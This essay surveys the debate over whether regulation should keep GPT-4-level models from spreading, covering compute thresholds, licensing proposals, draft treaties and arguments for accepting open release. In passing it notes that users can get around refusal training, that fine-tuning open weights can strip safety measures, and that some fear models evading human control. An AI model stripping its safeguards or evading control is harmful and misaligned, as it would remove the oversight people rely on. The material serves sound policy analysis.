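# Should AI regulation try to keep GPT-4-level models from becoming widely available?

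## What counts as a GPT-4-level model and as general availability

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. It was the strongest model the public could use at the time, and within weeks people were using it as a reference point in arguments about AI regulation. Some wanted the law to keep models this capable from becoming widely available. Others expected such models to spread whatever the law did, and wanted rules that assumed this. A third group thought the spread was unavoidable in the long run but worth slowing if somebody used the extra time. The dispute depends on how people define "as capable as GPT-4" and "generally available", and neither phrase has one obvious meaning.

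### GPT-4 in March 2023

OpenAI acknowledged at GPT-4's launch that people might barely notice the difference between it and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in casual conversation. The improvement showed on harder tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives both models' scores on exams written for people and on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions researchers use to compare models.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
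|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval (short Python programming tasks) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 53% | 75% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 260 | 392 |
| AP English Literature (graded 1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |

The last two rows matter as much as the others. GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392 was below the 5th percentile of human competitors, and it made no progress on the literature exam. OpenAI placed its bar exam result, the one the press repeated most, around the 90th percentile. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts a reanalysis by Martinez that put the same result at only the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July, and the written portions at the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys.

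OpenAI itself reported that GPT-4 had other weaknesses, including inventing facts and making simple reasoning errors. Its training data mostly ended in September 2021, and the standard version could handle only about a dozen pages of text at a time. GPT-4 could also take images as input, though OpenAI did not release that feature to the public at first.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the model series, credits the GPT-4 release with setting a precedent for publishing strengths and limitations side by side. That is fair for test scores but much less so for how the model was built, because OpenAI declined to disclose its size, hardware or training compute, citing both competition and safety.

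Outsiders therefore rely on estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (21 followed by 24 zeros). It based the figure on the training hardware and the length of the run, and labels it low-precision. By Epoch's count, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The usual figure for GPT-4's training cost comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Asked at an MIT event in April 2023 whether training had cost $100 million, he said it had cost more, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that his number may include earlier experiments, and estimates that the final training run of a leading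 model of that period cost tens of millions of dollars. The distinction matters for judging how hard GPT-4 was to copy, because a later developer who knows what works can skip many of the experiments.

### Weights, compute and thresholds

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, in a particular arrangement. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts those numbers step by step. The finished numbers, called the weights, fit in files. Anyone with the files can run the model on suitable hardware, or alter it, without asking the developer.

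Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, which developers usually count in FLOP (floating-point operations). One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, a run of GPT-4's estimated size would take roughly 110,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 chips for eleven weeks. Real training runs take longer because chips fall short of their rated speed.

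A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Thresholds appeal to lawmakers, several of whom have adopted one, because a company can estimate its training compute before it starts training, and the owner of the data centre can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds on those grounds, but only as a first filter to help regulators identify models that deserve a closer look. They call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and do not think a threshold alone should decide what a developer must do.

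### Three ways to read "as capable as GPT-4"

"GPT-4-level" could mean that a model matches GPT-4's benchmark scores, that its developer used as much compute, or that it can do the same things for its users. In March 2023 there was little reason to choose between these definitions, because GPT-4 ranked highest on all three. Since then, some models have met one definition but not another.

Benchmark scores became a less reliable guide to training compute because developers learned to get the same performance from less computation. When a company keeps its training compute secret, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark results, and it tested this method on models whose true compute it knew. The scores of Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, implied 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore cover that model if regulators went by its scores, but not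 if they went by its actual compute. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with more than four times its actual compute. Some errors ran the other way (Llama 3 405B scored like a somewhat smaller model), and the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, which is tolerable in a research database but a problem for a legal threshold.

Benchmark scores can also misstate a model's practical abilities. OpenAI included part of the training set for GSM-8K, a mathematics benchmark, in GPT-4's training data, so the model's 92% score overstates how well it could solve similar but unfamiliar problems. Scores can also understate what a model will later be able to do, which may matter more for regulation. Developers can improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples, and by making other additions. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work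 can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% of the original compute. A model's abilities can therefore grow considerably while its total training compute barely changes, and its scores at release are not an upper limit on what it can do a year later.

A definition based on what the model can do comes closest to what worries people, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. It is also the hardest to apply. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 before release because its own staff could not judge the answers in some high-risk fields. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests track risk better than compute does, but they rule them out as a first filter because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

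For the question of spread, capability still has to come first, because the harm a person can do with a model does not depend on what its developer spent. A GPT-4-level model is best defined as one about as capable as GPT-4 was at its release in March 2023. Benchmark scores are evidence of that level, and compute is weaker evidence. The definition needs a date because the name "GPT-4" did not refer to one fixed model even in 2023. OpenAI told developers that it would keep updating the model behind the label "gpt-4", and it promised to support the March version, under a separate label, only until June.

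### Three kinds of availability

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability* (2023) reported that on 6 July 2023 OpenAI declared GPT-4 generally available. The announcement covered only the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, access opened that day to existing customers with a record of successful payments. Since GPT-4's release, ordinary people had been able to use it, up to a usage cap, if they paid for ChatGPT Plus, while developers joined a waiting list and paid 3 cents per thousand tokens (word fragments) of input and 6 cents per thousand of output.

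Almost from the start, anyone willing to pay could use GPT-4 through OpenAI's service. OpenAI still controlled access, so it could monitor for abuse, change the model or withdraw it. It also trained the model to refuse some requests and reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for content that its rules forbade. OpenAI acknowledged that users could still get around this training, which is one reason it also wanted monitoring.

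Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), the US Commerce Department agency that studied such models for the White House, stresses that this lets developers build on earlier work and gives small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals tools they would otherwise lack. But it also means that no one controls who uses the model. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, warns that a person with full access to the weights of a model like today's can remove its safety measures by training it further. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

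Another form of availability is the ability to train such a model from scratch. In March 2023, that took a budget and a computing cluster that very few organisations had. The price has been falling, and if it falls far enough, restricting access to existing weights will achieve less, because people who cannot download a GPT-4-level model will be able to train one.

In the disputed sense of general availability, anyone can obtain and run a model of a given capability without a gatekeeper's consent. Publishing the weights achieves this directly. Cheaper training achieves it indirectly, because once a few dozen organisations can afford to train such a model, only one of them has to publish the weights. Since OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 from the day it was released, the debate over keeping such models from becoming widely available is about downloads and the cost of training.

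### Frontier targets, fixed-capability targets and the pause letter

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A frontier target concerns the most capable models at any given time. A government that wants to know how fast companies are approaching human-level AI has such a target, and it can concentrate on the handful of developers with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns one set level of ability, however old or cheap that ability becomes. Toner's example is preventing AI from helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. A government with this aim has to keep monitoring models after the frontier has moved past them, because the ability is still dangerous once it has become common.

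A fixed compute threshold doesn't serve either aim for long. The best models soon far exceed it, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. Meanwhile, the ability that once required that much compute becomes achievable with less, so models below the threshold can have it too. Heim and Koessler see reasons both to lower a threshold over time and to raise it, and they do not claim to know which should prevail.

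GPT-4 became the reference line when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) noted that they called for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it.

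The letter concerned the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, not the spread of models equal to it. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said that it did not seek to halt the use of systems already on the market, and that the pause would affect only a very small group of developers. A company that trained an exact equal of GPT-4 during the six-month pause and published the weights online would have complied with it. The signatories came closest to addressing spread when they asked for systems to help track leaked models.

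The Institute also did not settle what "more powerful" meant. Its FAQ restates the demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4" and proposes training compute as a proxy, perhaps with a threshold. OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so nobody outside the company could have said exactly where the limit was. That November, Aguirre, one of the Institute's founders, suggested that the estimate of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP might separate systems that compete with people from systems that surpass them, and argued for an indefinite hard limit on training compute. His main concern was still the frontier, whereas the question of whether GPT-4-level models should be widely available concerns a fixed level of capability, even though it uses the same yardstick.

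### The tools a regulator could use

- Licences to train would oblige a developer to get permission before a large run; in Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) the condition for access to large amounts of compute is a comprehensive risk assessment.
- Limits on releasing weights would forbid or postpone publication of models above some line, an option that NTIA weighed in its 2024 report on open models.
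- Security requirements would make developers guard their weights against hackers and insiders, since a stolen copy runs as well as a published one.
- Chip controls restrict who can buy the hardware for training, as the United States does with exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- Rules on use govern what people do with a model, such as fraud or automated hiring decisions, and a government can still enforce them against users after the weights are public.

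## The case for keeping such models from spreading

Containment is the view that regulation should keep models at a given level of capability from becoming widely available. Its supporters usually call it non-proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. They prefer measures that apply before a model is public, because rules on use come too late if the first serious misuse is a catastrophe.

Hardly anyone in this camp claimed that GPT-4 itself could cause a catastrophe. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 contributors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote that the models then on the market did not yet appear to have the dangerous capabilities that concerned them. The case for containing GPT-4-level models therefore depends on the risk that a release will have effects people can't predict beforehand or reverse afterwards,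 rather than on any harm the models had already done.

### The argument step by step

Put at its strongest, the argument has five premises.

1. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them or control who uses them.
2. Developers may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after they have released it.
3. People can make a released model more capable later, with new tools, better prompts and further training.
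4. Every open model is a base on which others can build something stronger without paying for the original training.
5. Nobody knows how capable a model has to be to cause a catastrophe, and a line drawn too high could cost far more than a line drawn too low.

Governments should therefore keep such models from becoming widely available even if no one has yet shown them to be dangerous, and should set the limit well below the level where they expect the danger to start.

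The claim that released models can't be recalled has the best evidence. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the files on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. The next month a Stanford group spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. The group later took the resulting model, Alpaca, offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for rebuilding it stayed on GitHub. Anderljung and colleagues cite both cases and add that running a finished model costs far less than creating it, so many more people can afford to misuse an advanced model than to build one. Publishing the weights lets those people use the model without paying to build it.

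In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare the weights of a dangerous model to a bioweapon recipe, which anyone can exploit indefinitely once it is public. If a model could help people make weapons of mass destruction, they think publishing it might be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to make bioweapons.

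The evidence that dangerous abilities surface late is more mixed. Researchers have seen skills such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi improve abruptly as models grew, but Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that others dispute how real these jumps are. They also describe a user who discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made GPT-3 malfunction, years after OpenAI first deployed the model. This is much less serious than a hidden ability to make pathogens, but it shows that a model can be in wide use for years before anyone notices something odd about it.

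Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that a company must deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. Taken alone, this supports broad access. Advocates of containment can reply that a company can learn the same things by selling access as a service, and can withdraw the service if it learns something alarming. This is a good reply on safety, but without open weights fewer academics can study large models and help the public hold developers to account.

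People can almost certainly improve a model after its release. By mid-2023 users knew that a language model solves more problems if they tell it to think step by step, and that it does much better with a calculator or a search engine. They could also have one model search for prompts that worked well on another, or build models into larger programs. With open weights, none of this requires the developer's cooperation. The five- to twentyfold estimate that Heim and Koessler cite indicates how large such improvements can be. A safety test before release therefore measures the model only with the tools available then, though people will keep using the weights with newer ones.

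Alpaca was also built on somebody else's open model. The Center for AI Policy (2023), a Washington advocacy group that wanted the United States to license advanced AI, worried that such building could undermine a future government halt on AI progress. A staff member argued that developers could get around a halt by improving the best open model until it reached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly everything. The staff member concluded that the government should keep the power to stop the best open model from getting better.

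The best-known illustration of the premise about uncertainty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that fears humanity will lose control of AI. MIRI argues that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, but not how far away, should slam on the brakes. Aguirre adds that humanity can wait to build a powerful system until it knows how to do so safely, but probably can't take one back.

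This is the weakest part of the argument, because it supports a safety margin but gives no way to decide how large it should be. By this reasoning, a lower limit is always safer. One commenter on the MIRI post thought that AI far beyond human ability might need only 10²⁰ FLOP of training, which is about 27 hours on a single H100, one of Nvidia's advanced AI chips. No government could enforce a limit that low. The driver in the fog also loses very little by stopping, whereas a society that sets its limit too low gives up medicines, software and research, and MIRI concedes that this would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". People who accept all five premises still disagree by a factor of a hundred about where to set the limit.

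### Fear of misuse and fear of losing control

Part of that disagreement comes from two different fears. Some supporters of containment worry about misuse, such as a terrorist who gets help with a pathogen. They think a dangerous model can exist safely inside a company that screens its customers and blocks bad requests. They need restrictions to start at the ability that would help the terrorist and to last until society has better defences.

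Others worry that the model itself will act against people's interests and that nobody will be able to stop it. In their view, the developer's own copy could cause the disaster, so a ban on publishing the weights wouldn't help much. They want to stop the training in every country until somebody knows how to make such systems safe, which could take decades. They care about open GPT-4-level models mainly because people could use them to build something stronger.

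Anderljung and colleagues include both helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons and evading human control in their list of dangerous capabilities. They propose that governments set safety standards for "frontier" models, require developers to register and report, and perhaps license the models' deployment or even development. They define frontier models as highly capable general models that could have such dangerous capabilities, but admit that this definition is too imprecise for a law. As a first filter, they suggest looking at models trained with more compute than any before, and mention 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

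Below that line they support open release, which they call an important public good. At the frontier they recommend following the practice of security researchers, who keep a flaw in widely used software quiet until there is a patch. Developers would withhold the weights of a potentially dangerous model until they could show that it was safe to deploy. This would probably not have restricted an exact copy of GPT-4, since the concern was the next generation of models.

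Anderljung and colleagues' own evidence also suggests that a ban on publishing weights would have a limited effect. Even when a developer offers a model only through an API, others commonly match or beat its results within one or two years. DeepMind apparently had a model that outperformed GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI announced it. Outside researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and publish the weights of their version. Anderljung and colleagues warn that these examples are not necessarily typical. If they are even roughly so, though, somebody else would have an equivalent model to publish within a year or two, and containing models for longer would require controlling training as well.

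Hendrycks and colleagues approach that problem through hardware. Their programme for keeping AI from terrorists and small hostile states has three pillars:

- Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping smugglers. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, and chips could check their own location and shut down if somebody moved them to the wrong country.
- Information security means guarding the weights and the research behind them. The aim is to keep out terrorists and disgruntled employees but not the intelligence services of a superpower, because companies that tried to do that would have to dismiss much of their foreign-born talent.
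- AI security means making it hard to misuse the models that the public can reach, with trained refusals, filters on what goes in and out, and identity checks for people such as virologists who have a good reason to ask dangerous questions.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match an expert virologist's ability. The ban depends on that ability rather than on an amount of compute, so it would cover a GPT-4-level model only if the model turned out to have it. The paper presents the barrier as temporary. It argues that non-proliferation "gives time" to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, a position close to that of people who defend delay as a goal in itself. For rival states racing towards superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work), it relies instead on mutual threats of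 sabotage.

### Limits on training

Proposals motivated by the risk of losing control of AI are stricter. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes allowing only one highly secure international laboratory to develop advanced AI. Elsewhere, training runs above a "Frontier Threshold" would come under national oversight, and runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold", for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal. It argues that governments could enforce the ban through cloud-computing companies, which already track how much computation their customers use, and cites Heim's estimate that probably only about 30 organisations could assemble enough chips for a leading model.

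They explicitly leave misuse of weaker models to others. They write that such models take supervised actions rather than autonomous ones, and that people can largely control them. This answer would not satisfy someone whose main fear is misuse, because a terrorist with an open model would be the one supervising it.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes the same cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which it describes as around the size of ChatGPT. It also proposes a lower danger threshold, without giving a number, above which companies would have to prove that a system was safe before building it. The paper is dated September 2025 but treats Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 as a future event, so its figures belong to the earlier debate. The cap was about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, so it would have forbidden anyone outside the international laboratory to train another GPT-4-level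 model with the methods of 2023.

Aguirre's plan leaves the exact limits open but gives an example of 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for running a model, so that the most general systems could not think much faster than people. One high-end gaming card of the period would have needed about a thousand years to reach the training limit. Developers would have to register any training run above a hundredth of that limit. He considers systems at or below GPT-4's level manageable, provided that somebody manages access to them. He wants strong restrictions on what developers may publish, like those on details of nuclear weapons and explosives. Of all these proposals, his comes closest to containing GPT-4-level models themselves. Companies could build them and sell access but could not freely release the weights of powerful ones.

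The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP worldwide and have inspectors approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and China would lead the coalition. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. With that many chips, someone violating the treaty would need two years to reach the banned level. The treaty would also outlaw some research on algorithms, since better algorithms would let people get around a limit on computation.

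They insist on a worldwide agreement because they think an American pause alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They acknowledge that their plan has serious drawbacks, including lost benefits, some risk of authoritarian abuse and the end of the American lead in AI. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

| Proposal | Main fear | Line | Compared with GPT-4 | Above the line |
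|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Both | Next generation, perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP | About 5 times its compute | Safety standards, perhaps a licence |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Loss of control | 10²⁴ FLOP | About a twentieth | Ban outside one laboratory |
| Miotti | Loss of control | 10²⁴ FLOP | About a twentieth | Ban outside one laboratory |
| Aguirre | Loss of control | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | About half | Ban, with limits on publication below it |
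| Center for AI Policy | Catastrophe in general | 70% on MMLU, among other tests | GPT-4 scored 86.4% | Licence |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Misuse | Skill of an expert virologist | Not comparable | Ban on publishing weights |
| Scher and colleagues | Loss of control | 10²⁴ FLOP | About a twentieth | Worldwide ban |

### The Center for AI Policy's 70% line

The Center for AI Policy's attempt to turn the argument into an American statute shows the practical difficulty better than any of the treaties do. It presented its plans in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk discuss ideas. A new federal authority would monitor AI hardware and license the development of frontier models, and developers would be strictly liable for severe harm. A model counted as frontier if it met any one of several criteria, including training cost, number of parameters, training on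 more than a trillion tokens, and a score of 70% on the MMLU benchmark. Even GPT-3.5 had reached that score, so every GPT-4-level model would have needed a licence.

When a reader asked how the group had arrived at 70%, it replied that the law needed a concrete definition. It acknowledged that this number did not mark the point where models become dangerous, and that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe. The group had set the threshold just above the 68.9% scored by Llama 2, Meta's newest open-weight model and the best available at the time. It reasoned that requiring a licence for anything weaker would achieve little, because anybody refused one could use Llama 2, while anything stronger might plausibly be "bootstrapped into something dangerous".

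Critics in the thread replied that the draft would cover an enormous number of harmless models. One searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and found 3,276 results. He argued that all of them would need government review, since Meta had trained Llama 2 on more than a trillion tokens. Another listed Falcon, Qwen, StarCoder and several other recent open models that met the same criterion. Dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, which a commenter described as "laughably far from threats", had also already passed the draft's benchmark threshold of 70%.

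The group had said its rules would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. After these objections, it changed the wording to say the rules would currently cover only a few large laboratories "and people working with their models". Critics pointed out that there were thousands of such people, and that users had downloaded the most popular Llama 2 weights more than 500,000 times.

Another objection was that an agency with thousands of applications for obviously safe models would either scrutinise them all, and become so unpopular that politicians abolished it, or approve them all without looking. One critic worried that limits on language models could push developers towards other designs that were harder to control. Some thought that no government could enforce a licence for fine-tuning without universal surveillance, an objection that opponents of containment have since developed much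 further. One participant, who was sympathetic to regulation, suspected that the argument over thresholds was partly a proxy for disagreement about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Most of the critics did not expect one, so they were unlikely to accept any threshold low enough to satisfy the group.

A staff member conceded several points, in answers labelled as personal opinions. The group would drop the criterion about training data. Models that met the definition but were clearly safe would get a fast-track exemption, and a later version would have tiers, with developers in the lower tiers only having to report. Existing open models would also be exempt. The group wanted to stop the open frontier from advancing, not to put released models "back in the box", which the staff member agreed was "intractable".

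That exemption was sensible and probably unavoidable, but it limits what containment can achieve. If nobody can recall a released model, and it makes no sense to restrict models weaker than one everybody already has, the threshold has to sit just above the best open model and rise whenever somebody publishes a better one. The group acknowledged this, noting that newer open models would probably appear before any law passed and that it could then raise the threshold.

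The rule could have kept GPT-4-level models from spreading only until the first one got out, whether through a leak, a foreign company or a developer who published before the law took effect. Released weights cannot be recalled, which is the best reason to act early. It is also why the group could offer nothing for models that were already out.

The exemption also conflicts with the concern about people building on open models. Llama 2 was 1.1 points below the threshold, and amateurs had closed that gap within weeks of its release. The draft would have required a licence for a small improvement that thousands of people could make at home to a model it exempted. A regulator could try to license every fine-tuned version, but that would bring back the critics' complaint about thousands of harmless models. It could instead raise the threshold enough to allow for fine-tuning, but that would give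 up some of the safety margin that justified setting it so low.

People who fear loss of control want to prevent the next, more powerful system, which is harder now that Llama 2 is openly available but still possible. The case for restricting models weakens more for people who fear misuse if anyone can already download a model with the ability they worry about.

### How the lines moved

The Center for AI Policy changed its threshold during the debate. The treaties' threshold stayed the same, but developers learned to train more capable models with that much compute. Hausenloy and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP in October 2023, and Scher and colleagues, a different group, chose the same figure two years later. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and believes the recent trend is faster. At a threefold rate, training with 10²⁴ FLOP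 in November 2025 would achieve what took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when OpenAI released GPT-4, which is almost exactly the estimate for GPT-4 itself.

In 2023, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped people from training GPT-4-level models. By late 2025, the same ban would have allowed such training, with monitoring. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw this and wanted to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. At the same rate of improvement, keeping the ban as strict as they first proposed would have meant lowering it to about 10²³ FLOP by late 2025.

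The stated aim of MIRI's proposed treaty is to prevent superintelligence, and it would let people go on using the AI that already exists. MIRI sets the training-compute threshold below the current frontier only as a precaution, because it doesn't believe today's leading models pose that danger. The models just above the threshold are DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), both of which are open-weight.

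## The case for accepting their spread

Acceptance is the view that regulation should assume GPT-4-level models will spread and should deal with what people do with them. It combines the claims that containment would fail and that trying it would do harm. People can hold either claim alone. Someone who expects containment to fail eventually might still want to try it, just as people lock doors that a determined burglar could break. Even those who think containment would do harm still have to weigh that harm against the disaster containment might prevent.

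### Why containment would fail

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set out the practical objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023), a response to proposals that only licensed companies should build the most advanced models.

The argument begins with the problem that a malicious developer can train a model without applying for a licence. The government therefore has to find unlicensed training runs, perhaps by making data centres report any customer who uses more than a set amount of computing power. This could work while a capable model takes a huge cluster to train. But several groups already publish all their code and training methods, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling as chips and algorithms improve, so more organisations can afford to train such a model each year. To catch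 every unlicensed run, the government has to monitor smaller and smaller amounts of computing power and persuade other countries to do the same, until there are too many possible developers to police.

OpenAI and others had suggested licensing only models above a compute threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this was perhaps more feasible but would still depend on either voluntary compliance by every capable developer or extraordinary government powers. They concluded that it would delay the spread of such models by "at most" a few years.

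Kapoor and Narayanan's main example was Falcon, one of the strongest open models of the time, which they estimated cost under $1 million to train. Its developer used 384 A100 chips for 60 days. Even running at their full rated speed, those chips would have supplied only about a thirtieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Falcon showed that a decent language model had become cheap to train, and they were betting that a GPT-4-level model would become cheap to train too.

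Kapoor and Narayanan later compared AI with nuclear weapons in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Governments could enforce the limits to some degree because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck.

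Advocates of containment would answer that governments can control AI through chips, which are physical and hard to make. The programme of Hendrycks and colleagues depends on tracking them, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, thought in *AI #16* (2023) that much depended on whether governments could use chips as a choke point, as they do fissile material. But the number of chips needed to train a GPT-4-level model keeps shrinking, whereas a bomb takes about as much uranium as it did decades ago. Once somebody has trained the model, anyone with the weights can also copy it for almost nothing.

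Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thought enforcement would lead to surveillance of personal computers. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he pointed out that people train models on the same kind of hardware they use to play computer games. Volunteers could pool their machines over the internet, as they had for scientific projects such as Folding@Home, and a government determined to stop them would have to monitor every home computer.

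At their rated speed, about 25,000 high-end gaming cards of the period could have matched GPT-4's training compute in a month. In practice, home internet connections would slow the cards down badly, and Howard himself called such a campaign difficult to organise. He overreached in claiming that only bombing data centres and monitoring all computers could enforce what Anderljung and colleagues had proposed. Their proposal concerned the few companies training the largest models, which a government can find without monitoring personal computers. His objection is much stronger against a fixed-capability target, because the government would have to keep enforcing it after the necessary computing power had become common.

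MIRI's draft treaty would limit private chips and research into algorithms, which suggests that Kapoor and Narayanan were right about where enforcement leads. But "infeasible" seems too strong a word for containment, because governments willing to impose such tight controls might contain these models for a long time. The real dispute is whether the danger justifies those controls.

### The harm of trying

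Howard thought that containing AI models could be more dangerous than the models themselves. He argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool, whether it is a pen, a computer or a language model. The only way to be sure that people won't misuse a model is to deny them access to the model itself and offer them a restricted service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. People inside the company still have the full model and can retrain it, study its weights, use it without filters and build the next model with its help.

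Howard expects that if AI becomes extremely powerful, this difference in access will create an imbalance of power that no society can survive. Everyone who wants to compete will try to get the full model. A large company or a government can afford to train its own, while others can steal the weights or bribe an employee. Big companies, states and organised criminals would end up with the full technology, while the law-abiding public would have only the restricted service.

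Howard also considers what happens if AI stalls. Licensing would then be unnecessary and would give incumbents some unfair advantages, which he says society could live with. He argues that licensing would do the most damage if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is the future its supporters fear. This directly challenges the precautionary case for containment, since it means a stricter limit isn't automatically safer.

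Kapoor and Narayanan describe five harms that could occur with much weaker AI.

- When thousands of applications use one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all.
- If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person whom it scores badly may get rejected everywhere.
- A few companies decide what their chatbots may talk about, and so influence the limits of acceptable speech.
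- Chatbots that express opinions could shift the views of very large numbers of people.
- Companies that help write the licensing rules can use them to keep out competitors, and can dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. This is known as regulatory capture.

The worry about shared flaws is a weaker argument for open weights than it looks, because open models can share flaws too. A flaw in Llama 2 could have carried over to the thousands of models built on it, and nobody could have fixed every copy. OpenAI, by contrast, can fix its service for all its customers at once. Many different models give better protection than one open model, though a licence that only a few companies can get would probably reduce the variety.

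The concerns about hiring and speech are more convincing, but licensing would be only one cause of these problems. Kapoor and Narayanan expected a few big technology companies to profit most from AI even as models spread. Howard adds that these companies have more data than their rivals and collect still more as people use their products.

From outside the United States, the same concentration looks like dependence on a foreign power. Prakash (2026), in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, urged India to promote open models for the sake of its "digital sovereignty". He was responding to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had offered to only a few organisations.

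Restricting the models would also hinder outside research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), another Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research requires. Howard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic justify building models they consider potentially dangerous by arguing that understanding the risks requires access to the best systems. By that reasoning, independent researchers need access too.

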